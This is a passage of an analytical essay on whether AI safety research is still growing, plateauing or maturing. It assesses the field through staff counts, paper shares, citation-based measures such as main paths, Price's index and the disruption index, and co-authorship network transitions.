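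| Year | New organisations | Their present staff (FTEs) | Running total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 264 | – |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 386 | 46% |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025 | 5 | 24 | 604 | 4% |

Data from an incomplete year can make a field look as if it is reaching its ceiling. One reader asked McAleese how sure he was that growth was exponential, since the 2025 point made the curves look more like S-curves. McAleese answered that it was only September, so organisations founded later in the year weren't in the data yet.

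The answer is reasonable but probably explains only a small part of the bend. If organisations had kept appearing at the same pace until December, the 24 new FTEs would have become about 32, and growth in 2025 would have been just under 6%. The true number may be higher, since new groups take a while to get noticed. The dating method probably matters more. If a group started in 2021 with five people and has 40 now, the method puts all 40 in 2021 and shows no growth afterwards. Hiring at existing organisations never appears in the year it happened, so the most recent years will look flat for as long as organisations keep growing after they are founded.

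The same method casts doubt on whether the field grew faster than the 2022 forecast predicted. McAleese had put the field at about 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so a prediction of 484 for 2025 meant growth of about 17% a year. The revised list implies 386 for 2022 and 604 for 2025, which is 16% a year. The field may have beaten the forecast only because the revised list counts more people in 2022, including some at organisations the earlier count had missed and some who hadn't been hired yet.

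The headcount data support neither a plateau nor steady exponential growth. The remedy is simple but slow, and requires recording every organisation's staff once a year, keeping the old records, and reporting growth separately for organisations that appear in both years.

### The paper shares

The paper counts don't have this problem, because each paper has a date. What they need is a measure of growth that allows for a ceiling, since safety's share of all papers can't go above 100%. Log-odds do this. If p is the share, the log-odds are

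ln(p / (1 − p))

If a share p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by the same amount, r, every year. Equal yearly increases therefore mean that the share is following such a curve, while shrinking increases mean that growth has slowed by more than the approach to 100% would explain. For any other ceiling C, the same test applies to ln(p / (C − p)).

Here are the steps for the three-conference series since 2022, calculated from the paper counts and not from rounded shares:

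| Years | Share of accepted papers | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds, ceiling of 100% | Rise in log-odds, ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.96% to 1.53% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2023–24 | 1.53% to 4.15% | 2.63 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| 2024–25 | 4.15% to 6.07% | 1.92 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 2025–26 | 6.07% to 8.34% | 2.27 | 0.34 | 1.18 |

With a ceiling of 100%, relative growth peaked in 2023–24 and has since dropped to slightly below its earlier pace. The peak is real in the sense that counting error can't account for it. The fall from 1.03 to 0.40 is more than four times the size that chance would typically produce. *Whose Safety?* has the same peak, with rises of 1.01 in 2023–24 and 0.49 in 2024–25. (Why the jump happened is a separate question, and an outside cause may be responsible.)

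The further fall from 0.40 to 0.34 means very little, because counting error alone gives the difference between those two steps a standard error of about 0.1. The 2026 figure also lacks NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year. If the share is rising throughout the year, leaving out the latest papers lowers the figure slightly, which is the problem of the incomplete final year again. *Whose Safety?* avoided this problem by dropping 2026, although its team had already collected some of that year's papers. Dropping the year is safer when conferences differ from one another, but it loses a year of data.

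If the ceiling is 10%, the last column still peaks in 2023–24, but the latest step is 1.18, up from 0.78, so the decline is no longer steady. The share covered more than half of the remaining distance to the ceiling in one year. At 8.3%, it would be well past the midpoint of 5%, with most of its growth over, whereas under a ceiling of 100% it would still be near the bottom of the curve.

We can't choose between a ceiling of 100% and one of around 10% from the data alone. A literal 100% is absurd, because it would mean that machine learning researchers eventually did nothing but safety. A ceiling of around 10% is more plausible, since AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025 in the ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?*. But safety has already passed ethics, and there's no obvious reason for it to stop at a similar level.

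The two assumptions lead to different forecasts for 2027. If log-odds keep rising by 0.34 a year towards 100%, the share will be about 11.3%. If the ceiling is 10% and the steps stay between 0.78 and 1.18, the share will be between 9.2% and 9.4%. One more year of complete data could therefore rule out a 10% ceiling, but not one of 20% or 30%.

The column of percentage points suggests a third description, linear growth. Since 2023 the share has risen by roughly two percentage points a year, and a straight line would fit the four data points fairly well. The middle of a logistic curve also looks like a straight line, and four data points are too few to draw much from either the fit or the resemblance.

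### What a real plateau looks like

It helps to compare this with cases where growth did level off, or where someone had much better reason to think so. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian who helped found the quantitative study of science, worked with nearly 300 years of data. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he reported that the numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing almost a millionfold in total.

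Price explained the steady rate through citations. An average paper was cited about once a year, and a new paper cited about twelve others, so each existing paper led to roughly a twelfth of a new one each year. This produces growth of about 8% a year for as long as there are people to write new papers and money to fund them.

Price thought that both were running short in the richest countries. Since about 1950, scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further behind the old trend, though they were still growing fast. Recovery from the Second World War had hidden the change at first. Price relied on a gap that had widened over some fifteen years from a trend that had held for centuries, together with a plausible reason for a limit; a single low year would not have been enough.

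Price also calculated that the change from free growth to saturation on a logistic curve takes about three doubling times, wherever the ceiling is. (With the formula above, a quantity grows from about 26% to 74% of its ceiling in that time.) For science in rich countries, that meant 30 to 45 years from 1950.

Even with data like these, it is hard to agree on when the turn came. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) began with one of Price's own graphs, of scientific journals founded worldwide, and argued that science had stopped expanding about 25 years earlier, around 1970. Price thought the trouble had started around 1950 and expected it to last until at least 1980.

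The same rule gives a rough idea of how long an observer of AI safety has to wait. At 21% a year, the number of researchers doubles in about 3.6 years, so a real levelling-off would take about eleven years. The share of papers has lately been growing faster, with its log-odds rising by about 0.37 a year, so it would take between five and six years to level off. Relative growth peaked only in 2023–24.

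Some machine learning topics have levelled off recently enough to compare with safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into more than 300 topics. Research on neural machine translation and on graph neural networks (models for network data) was flat or falling, while safety and robustness had the steepest growth of all.

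The clearest plateau is in the use of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test for image recognition. The number of papers using it peaked in 2022. Over the next two full years, the total number of papers in the collection grew by half, from 16,951 to 25,538, so the use of ImageNet has almost certainly stopped growing. Safety's share of the collection, by contrast, has risen every year since 2022.

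The most recent year in this dataset, 2025, needs the same caution as the others because the collection is incomplete, with only 18,145 papers for that year. Xue and colleagues measure each topic's growth by comparing its paper counts in 2023 and 2025, so a topic that held the same share of papers in both years would seem to shrink by 7% a year. Some topics near the line between growing and declining are probably misclassified, but safety grew fast enough for its growth to show anyway.

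A report of "slowing growth" should also specify whether the slowdown is in a field's share or in its number of papers. Ethics research has levelled off in share, but *Whose Safety?* counted 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, up from 318 in 2020.

Net growth figures can also hide changes in how many people enter and leave a field. In an example of Price's, the number of authors grew 7% a year because new authors entered at a rate of perhaps 17% and others left at a rate of 10%, since most authors who publish one or two papers never publish again. The number of safety researchers could therefore stop growing because fewer people arrive or because more leave, and a total headcount can't distinguish between the two.

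Models of how a topic becomes exhausted suggest that a slowdown will be hard to see until quite late. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) describes one in which a problem consists of a fixed number of smaller problems, each yielding one paper. The number of papers next year is proportional to this year's number multiplied by the number of small problems still unsolved. Suppose there are 1,000 small problems, the first year brings ten papers, and the number would grow by 50% a year if the problems never ran out. Yearly growth is then 49% at first and still 38% between the fourth and fifth years, a drop that ordinary noise would hide in a series this small. The yearly number peaks at about 80 papers in the ninth year, when researchers have solved only about 40% of the small problems.

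In that model, the peak in papers comes while more than half the work is left to do. The model also assumes that the list of small problems never grows, but research often adds to it. In Price's account, as Vitanov and Ausloos summarise it, growth slows once the new ideas are used up, until another trend emerges and a new stage of growth begins. A field that has levelled off for several years may therefore be finished or between two S-curves, and its growth curve will look the same in either case until the second S-curve starts.

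## Using citations to see whether research builds on earlier results

The number of papers can rise for years even if later papers don't build on earlier ones. In that case, there's little reason to expect increasing returns. Citations are the largest record of who built on what, though authors also cite for other reasons, such as courtesy.

### Citation totals

The number of citations that safety papers receive depends heavily on how fast the field is growing. In Price's study, the average paper received about one citation a year, and the literature grew by 8% a year. Suppose instead that the literature doubles every year, as the conference papers in *Whose Safety?* roughly did. Each year then brings as many new papers as already exist. If each new paper has twelve references, as in Price's study, the average existing paper gets twelve citations a year. That is twelve times as many as before,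 even though new papers build on earlier work no more than they used to.

Science as a whole has the same problem in a milder form. *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. The total number of references doubled about every twelve years, because more papers were published and their reference lists grew longer. The top 1% of papers published in 1965 had about 50 citations five years later, compared with more than 100 for the top 1% published in 2000.

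Early citation counts can also miss important work, and most AI safety papers are less than five years old. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines papers that directly link two concepts previously connected only through a chain of other concepts, leaving an unexplored gap between them. One example is Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules could solve a mathematical routing problem. Papers that opened a gap received fewer citations in their first five years than papers that made a new link without opening one, but more over twenty years.

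### Five measures of building

The measures below come closer to showing whether researchers build on one another's results. Like the earlier predictions, these come mostly from reasoning.

| Measure | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references that go to other papers in the field | Low | Rising | High and steady |
| Longest chain of citations within the field | Short | Lengthening quickly | Lengthening slowly |
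| Price's index, the share of references under five years old | Unstable, with few papers to cite | High | Falling |
| Turnover among the 50 most-cited papers | Unstable, or low if everyone cites the same founding texts | High | Low |
| Average disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources | High | Falling | Low |

### References inside the field

To find the share of references that stay inside the field, an analyst takes all the safety papers from one year and divides the number of references to other safety papers by the total number of references. The analyst should define safety the same way as in the paper count. Forum posts take extra work because many citation databases leave them out.

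A rising share would fit the typical life cycle that Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) describe in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, in which a field becomes more cohesive after it emerges. But in a field growing this fast, the share also rises because there is more to cite. The fairest comparison is probably with another machine learning topic that had a similar size and growth rate. If that topic's share rose just as much, the rise in AI safety's share isn't evidence of anything special about safety.

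### Citation chains and main paths

The share of references that point to work inside the field can be high even if every paper cites the same three founding texts and ignores everything since. The length of citation chains shows whether papers also build on later work. If paper D cites C, C cites B and B cites A, the chain has three links, but if B, C and D all cite only A, no chain has more than one.

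Main path analysis looks for the chain that best represents a field's development. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, describe a common version, which works like this:

1. Draw an arrow from each older paper to every newer paper that cites it. The arrows follow time, so they can't form a loop.
2. Choose a starting paper and a final paper, and keep only the papers that lie on some route between them.
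3. Give each arrow a weight equal to the number of complete routes that pass through it. If two routes lead from the start to the older paper, and two lead from the newer paper to the end, the weight is 2 × 2 = 4.
4. Add up the weights along every route. The main path is the route with the highest total.

Price and Evans tested this on artificial networks and on more than twenty real ones. Taking the longest path, meaning the one with the most links, gave similar results and was much easier to compute. They also found that any single path leaves out many papers of about equal importance, so they recommend looking at all the papers on any longest path.

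Citation chains get longer as papers accumulate, even if authors pick their references at random, which makes it hard to tell a field's phase from chain length alone. An analyst should therefore shuffle the references, keeping each paper's date and number of references the same, and compare the chain lengths in the real and shuffled networks. Only the difference between them could be evidence that research builds on earlier results.

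Citation chains may also break for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) predicts a main path in a self-contained field, one that draws little on others. AI safety constantly draws on machine learning. If a safety paper inspires a general training method and another safety paper uses that method, a network of only safety papers won't show the connection.

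You can't tell from a chain of citations whether the results in it are true. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) traces a main path through research on Alzheimer's disease that includes a retracted paper. Sixteen other papers on the path cite the retracted paper, and thirteen of them were published in the years after the retraction.

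### The age of references

Price's index, named after Derek de Solla Price, is the share of references that are under five years old. A high value suggests that researchers are working from recent results, while a falling one suggests that they increasingly depend on an older core of papers.

This index also depends on growth. If a literature has been growing at a yearly rate g for a long time, the share of its papers that are under five years old is

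1 − 1/(1 + g)^5

An author who picked papers from that literature at random would produce a Price's index of the same size. The index would be 32% with growth of 8% a year, 61% with growth of 21%, and 97% if the literature doubled every year. So an index of 80% in a field that doubles every year would mean that authors prefer older papers. If growth then slowed to 21%, the index could fall sharply without any change in what researchers find useful. The gap between the observed index and the one that growth alone would produce is therefore a better measure than the index itself.

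Search tools also affect the age of references. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) studied the references in 60.8 million papers published between 1960 and 2015. The oldest reference in a typical paper got older over time, and among well-cited papers this sped up after 2000. He, Sun and Lu think the acceleration is probably due to online databases. Pan and colleagues found that the share of references between about 6 and 50 years old rose by 25% on average over the period they studied. A small decline in AI safety's index could be part of this wider trend.

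### Turnover among the most-cited papers

If new results keep replacing old ones, the list of most-cited papers should change from year to year. The best-known study of this, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. It ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year, counting only that year's citations from within the subject. It then calculated the rank correlation between each year's list and the next, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

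The correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In very large fields, the top papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. New papers in these fields rarely rose to the top gradually. Papers from 1980 that ever reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000.

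Electrical and electronic engineering shows how attention shifts within one field as it grows:

| Papers per year | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Chu and Evans suggest two mechanisms. Readers who face too many papers make sense of new ones by relating them to famous ones, so authors relate their work to the famous papers and cite them again. New ideas also compete for attention, and when they arrive too quickly, none holds it long enough to spread through the field.

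This could happen simply because a field has found something worth building on, as Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's *Supplementary Information*. A small field may try various approaches until it settles on a productive set of core papers, which then attract more people. They can't rule this out directly, but they try to separate the effect of size from that of time. When they compared each subject only with itself and allowed for the year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw difference between subjects of 1,000 and 100,000 papers is about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so more than half of it seems to come from something other than size.

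In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) also found that the 50 most-cited papers had become more stable in every discipline they studied. They then simulated a literature in which authors find papers partly at random and partly because others have cited them. As the simulated literature grew exponentially, older papers came to dominate, even though the model did not assume that ideas were running out.

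A stable list of most-cited papers doesn't show that a field is saturating, and it may not even be a bad sign. In molecular biology, a 1976 paper has been the most cited every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure small quantities of protein, and it probably ranks first because so many people use the method. Chu and Evans themselves say the field is hardly stagnant.

AI safety is still at the small end of their range of field sizes. If it produces between 1,000 and 10,000 papers a year, the correlation should be roughly 0.25 to 0.5, based on their figures. A much higher correlation would be worth investigating, though a research area within machine learning may not behave like a whole subject.

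### The disruption index

The disruption index is the most popular of these measures and also the most disputed. Funk and Owen-Smith designed it for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to papers. For any given paper, called the focal paper, it is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

Ni is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its sources, Nj is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its sources, and Nk is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the focal paper. If six of ten later papers cite only the focal paper, two cite it along with its sources, and two cite only the sources, then D = (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4.

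The index, D, runs from −1 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the focal paper made its sources unnecessary, and a low score that it consolidated them. A low score isn't a failure. The papers that cite both the focal paper and its sources (Nj) may be the best available evidence of whether research accumulates. If all eight papers that cite the focal paper also cited its sources, D would fall to −0.8, even though the literature would be more tightly connected.

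The average should therefore fall as a field matures, and it seems to. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* compared fields on arXiv at different stages and found the most disruption in the earliest stage. In Chu and Evans's data, 49% of papers scored above zero in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% in fields with 10,000 and 13% in fields with 100,000.

The main objection is that longer reference lists push the index towards zero. Suppose the authors of the focal paper had added one reference to a famous paper that 90 other later papers cite. Nk would rise from 2 to 92, and D would drop from 0.4 to 4/100 = 0.04, although the focal paper's contribution would be the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, explain this by rewriting the formula as

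D = [(Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj)] / (1 + Rk), where Rk = Nk / (Ni + Nj)

The part in square brackets stays between −1 and 1, but Rk has no upper limit and grows as reference lists get longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and colleagues controlled for such changes in a regression on 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that the trend over time was no bigger than noise. In an earlier simulation, reported in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), the index became much steadier once journals capped reference lists.

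Missing data push the index the other way. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) points out that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1. This could be a serious problem for early alignment research, because a paper that cites only forum posts would look maximally disruptive in a database that leaves out those posts.

Supporters of the index reply that the decline also appears in other measures. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Funk, who helped invent the index, list 105 studies. Most report falling disruption, including some that use the text of patents or the features of cars instead of citations. They also argue that an artefact would affect every field alike, whereas some fields, often young or fast-changing ones, are exceptions. Disruption has risen in fetal surgery, for instance.

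That argument is weaker than it sounds, because reference lists and missing data also vary between fields. The inventory's studies of AI have conflicting results. One finds that disruption in AI research declined from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning became dominant. Another, which measures disruption from the meaning of the text, finds a decline among AI researchers' papers between 1961 and 2023, and a third finds a decline in nearly every category of AI patent. If the rise after 2014 is real, it could mark the start of a new S-curve, with a new method displacing an old literature.

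It is also unclear whether the index picks out disruptive papers at all. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested the original index and seven variants on 10.7 million papers. They checked how often each index ranked a paper linked to a major prize or milestone above another paper, where guessing would be right half the time. The original index was right 47% of the time on average across five kinds of honour. For papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, it was right only 25% of the time, so it usually ranked them below other papers. The best variant reached 88%, but citation totals reached 95%, and none of the eight indices consistently improved on the totals when combined with them.

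Prize-winning papers aren't necessarily disruptive, as Zhou and colleagues admit, and famous papers tend to have many citations, so the test favours citation totals. Still, an analyst would need better evidence than this to judge a field's phase by its disruption scores. Anyone who uses the index should at least compare papers that have similar reference lists and have had equal time to collect citations. The original index was higher ten years after publication than after five for more than 60% of the papers in Zhou and colleagues' test.

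### The evidence for alignment

No one appears to have published a main-path or citation-depth study of AI alignment. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) was an early quantitative study of the safety literature, but its main result was that activity had increased significantly since 2015. Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors, which shows who works with whom but not whose results they use.

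Such a study would be fairly easy. *Whose Safety?* and the AI Safety Research Tracker selected papers by content, so their lists would suit the study better than Corm's citation-based database. Someone would need to download the references, add the missing forum posts and preprints, and calculate the longest chains for each year.

The most direct recent evidence comes from a small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026). Navaie read ten alignment papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that do is 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research.

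Navaie acknowledges that the sample is tiny and that only one person coded it. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

Another problem is that Navaie checked what each paper itself cites, but other researchers usually replicate a result after it comes out, too late for the paper to cite them. Most papers would therefore fail this test even in a field where people routinely check each other's work. The pilot is reasonable evidence that authors rarely arrange an outside check before publishing. Finding out whether anyone checks afterwards would require following the citations forward and looking for replications among the later papers.

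*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study of a neighbouring literature. It examines whether research on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, uses interpretability work. Critics had complained that such work rarely helps anyone build better models. The study draws on a citation network of 185,384 papers around the two main NLP conferences, covering 2018 to 2023, and a survey of 138 people in the field.

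Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. The most influential papers were cited mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other parts of NLP that, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar, were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. But about a third of those 456 papers proposed a new method. For example, some methods for reducing social bias in models drew on data that interpretability researchers had made to measure stereotypes.

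The effect on the most prominent work was smaller. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did.

This shows that people use interpretability results, but it doesn't place the area on a returns curve. It doesn't measure how use has changed over time. It also covers much more than safety, since Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims to better understand how language systems work. And it leaves out ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, along with the forum and company blog posts where much safety-motivated interpretability research appears.

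The study raises a problem with using the share of references inside the field as a measure. If safety research succeeds, ordinary AI developers should use it, and their citations would come from outside the field. An analyst who looks only at citations between safety papers could miss the most valuable cases of research building on earlier results. A field can also have a high internal share because its members have stopped reading anything else. Mosbach and colleagues mention earlier work that found NLP was becoming more insular.

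### Telling use from mention

None of these measures distinguishes a citation that a paper depends on from one in a list of related work. Semantic Scholar's automatic labels, which mark citations as background, method or result, are an easy way to start separating the two. But they probably miss some uses, because a researcher may take a whole hypothesis from an earlier finding and cite it only in the introduction, where it looks like background. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 60% of respondents who didn't work on interpretability said interpretability research gave them research ideas.

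Reading a sample is slower but more reliable. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Take a random sample of citations between safety papers, with the same number for each year in which the later papers appeared.
2. Read every passage where the later paper refers to the earlier one.
3. Ask what would happen to the later paper if the earlier result were false, or its method, data or code had never existed. If an argument or experiment would fail, the citation is a use. If the authors could delete a sentence and carry on, it is a mention.
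4. Settle borderline cases in advance. An attempt to replicate or refute a result should count as a use, because the later paper couldn't exist without it. A comparison with an older method is harder to classify and is best reported separately.
5. Have two people code each citation without seeing the other's answers, and publish how often they agree.

For example, a paper that trains a model to be deceptive and then tests an existing detection method on it is using that method. If its introduction also lists five other papers on deception, those citations are probably mentions.

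A sample of 200 citations from each of two years is enough to detect a rise in use from 20% to 40%, but not one from 20% to 25%, because the standard error of each year's share would be about three percentage points.

The share of citations that use earlier results should increase as a field enters the accelerating phase, and the results people use should be fairly recent. In a saturating field, the share may stay high while the results people use get older. Unlike the length of chains or the number of citations, this share doesn't rise automatically when more people publish.

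Citation counts can miss reliance on a result once it becomes standard, because people may then use it without citing anyone. Houssard and colleagues point to earlier research in which key concepts stayed in use after the references to them disappeared. In such cases, citations would fall just as researchers came to depend on the result completely. Searching the full text of papers for the names of methods, datasets and software would catch some of these cases.

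## Using co-authorship to see whether a field has formed

Researchers can cite one another for years without working together, but to write a paper together they usually need more in common, including some shared concepts and methods. Co-authorship patterns may therefore show when scattered groups have become a single field.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied this pattern in nine fields, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. Each field began as small groups with no co-authors in common. As it grew, the groups joined into a giant component, in which a chain of co-authors connected almost any two researchers in the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare this to boiling. Water and liquid helium boil at different temperatures but follow the same mathematical pattern as they approach the boiling point. Similarly, the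 fields joined up at very different sizes, but one set of equations fits all nine reasonably well near that point, though the data there are noisy.

### Finding the point where groups join

The test takes five steps:

1. Collect the field's papers from as close to its beginning as possible, and decide how to match names. Keeping only a first initial and surname merges different people, while keeping full names splits anyone who signs papers in more than one way.
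2. For each year, build a network of everyone who has published in the field so far. Link any two people who have written at least one of its papers together. Count the authors, N, and the links, E.
3. Fit the curve E = cN^a. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope a.
4. Calculate the share of authors in the largest component each year. The share starts high, because the authors of the first paper are the whole field. It falls as other groups appear and rises again when they join.
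5. Measure the size of the other clusters by squaring the number of authors in each one, adding up the squares and dividing by N. The critical size is the number of authors at which this measure peaks and the largest component begins to take over.

For example, if 100 authors work in 50 pairs, the measure in step 5 is 49 × 2²/100, or about 2. If they work in ten groups of ten, it is 9 × 10²/100, or 9. If eight of those groups then merge into one, two groups remain outside the largest component and the measure falls to 2.

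The exponent a shows whether researchers gain co-authors as the field grows. Every link connects two people, so the average number of links per author is

2E/N = 2cN^(a − 1)

If a = 1, the average number of links per author stays at 2c as the field grows. If a is above 1, the average rises, which network scientists call densification. Each doubling in the number of authors raises the average by 28% when a is 1.36, but by less than 4% when a is 1.05.

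A field can have many co-authorship links without forming one connected network, because many of the links are between members of the same team. If three people write only with one another, each has two links but no connection to anyone outside the group. The average number of links per author at the critical size therefore differs from field to field.

For nanotechnology, c is 0.07, a is 1.36 and the critical size is 1,460 authors. The formula gives 2 × 0.07 × 1,460^0.36, or about 1.93 links per author. Bettencourt and Kaiser directly measured 3.72, almost twice as many. They explain that the formula tends to underestimate links while a network is small, but in their results it is too low for four fields and too high for the other five, so it is safer to count the links.

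| Field | Authors in the data | Exponent a | Critical size (authors) | Links per author at critical size, from formula | Links per author at critical size, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 | 4.39 | 4.01 |
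| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |

The critical sizes range from 18 to 6,285 authors. The smallest don't mean much, since a handful of papers could have 18 authors between them.

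### Cold fusion and other hard cases

A test of whether a field has formed should also give a negative result when one hasn't. In an earlier paper, *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) studied seven successful fields and one failure, cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature. By 2005 cold fusion had 871 papers and 1,637 authors, but its exponent was 0.99 ± 0.02, which is consistent with 1, and no giant component had formed. The field's size doesn't explain this, because eight of the nine fields in the table had formed a giant component by the time they had 1,460 authors.

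In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur conclude that co-authors in "pathological" fields seemingly never form one connected network. Their only example is cold fusion, which is weak evidence for a general claim. Many laboratories presumably tried cold fusion once and moved on, which would leave separate groups of co-authors even if the theory were sound.

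Quantum computing may be the better evidence, because it allows a comparison within one field. Before 1994–95 it had no unified conceptual framework, and its co-authorship network grew slightly without densifying. The network densified once researchers had quantum algorithms to work on. But someone applying the test in 1993 would have found much the same pattern as in cold fusion, so an exponent near 1 can't distinguish a pre-threshold field from a dead end.

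H5N1 influenza is awkward in a different way. In 2008 Bettencourt and Kaiser thought that public alarm was driving the field, and that it might not yet have concepts or techniques of its own. Its exponent was barely above 1, yet the 2015 paper includes it among the fields that joined up. If both descriptions are right, a giant component can form without the shared ideas that are supposed to produce it. (The 2015 exponent may also be out of date. It is still 1.05, the same as in 2008, although the number of authors in the data had risen from 1,281 to 66,629.)

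Career structures offer another explanation. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, connect distant groups by moving every few years and publishing at each stop. Postdoc positions last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, so researchers move less often, and the biomedical fields densified less. A giant component may therefore partly reflect how a field employs its young researchers.

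### Tests on more fields

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a program to identify fields instead of choosing them by hand. It sorted 189,000 condensed matter physics preprints from 1992 to 2015 into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without information about who had worked with whom.

In 22 topics, the groups first linked end to end into a treelike network with long branches, and later became densely connected. Another 17 topics reached only the treelike stage, and 9 showed little or no sign of a giant component, which leaves two topics unaccounted for. The average number of steps between members distinguishes the two stages, because it grows while groups are joining end to end and shrinks once people form links across the network. Random sets of papers behaved very differently, so the accumulation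 of papers doesn't by itself explain the pattern.

Fewer than half of the topics completed the transition, but Citron and Way warn against treating the rest as immature, because groups in some established subjects rarely collaborate and missing papers can hide connections. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 records from a journal database, ten mostly experimental topics formed large components that the preprints had not shown, because experimentalists post fewer preprints. A count of AI safety authors that leaves out forum posts could miss connections in the same way.

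The result also depends on how long a link lasts. Most studies keep a link even if the two people never work together again. When Citron and Way removed links that researchers hadn't renewed within two or five years, some giant components formed much more slowly or not at all. Quantum computing looked almost the same with five-year links as with permanent ones, so its researchers were still collaborating. It would be sensible to run the test with both permanent and expiring links.

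### When the data begin

An older objection is that clusters of co-authors may only appear to join because of when the data begin. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* (Barabási, Jeong and colleagues, 2001) studied mathematics and neuroscience papers from 1991 to 1998. The share of authors in the largest cluster grew in both subjects, reaching about 90% in neuroscience. But neither subject was new, and two people who had written together in 1989 appeared unconnected until they did so again. The data were therefore gradually revealing a cluster that already existed.

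Barabási and colleagues also simulated a growing network and recorded only the people who joined after a certain point. The average distance between members seemed to fall, although in the full network it was rising. A fall in measured distance therefore may not mean that a field is coming together.

They believed that in most fields nearly all authors belong to one cluster from very early on. But they had no data on the beginning of either subject, and their objection is weaker against Bettencourt and Kaiser, who tried to follow fields from their inception. The cold fusion network stayed split into separate clusters even though its data accumulated in the same way. The nanotechnology case is less clear, because its data start in 1990 and many of its first authors had probably worked together before then.

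One way to check is to repeat the analysis with later starting dates. If the network joins up in 2018 with data starting in 2015, but in 2021 with data starting in 2018, the starting date is probably producing the result.

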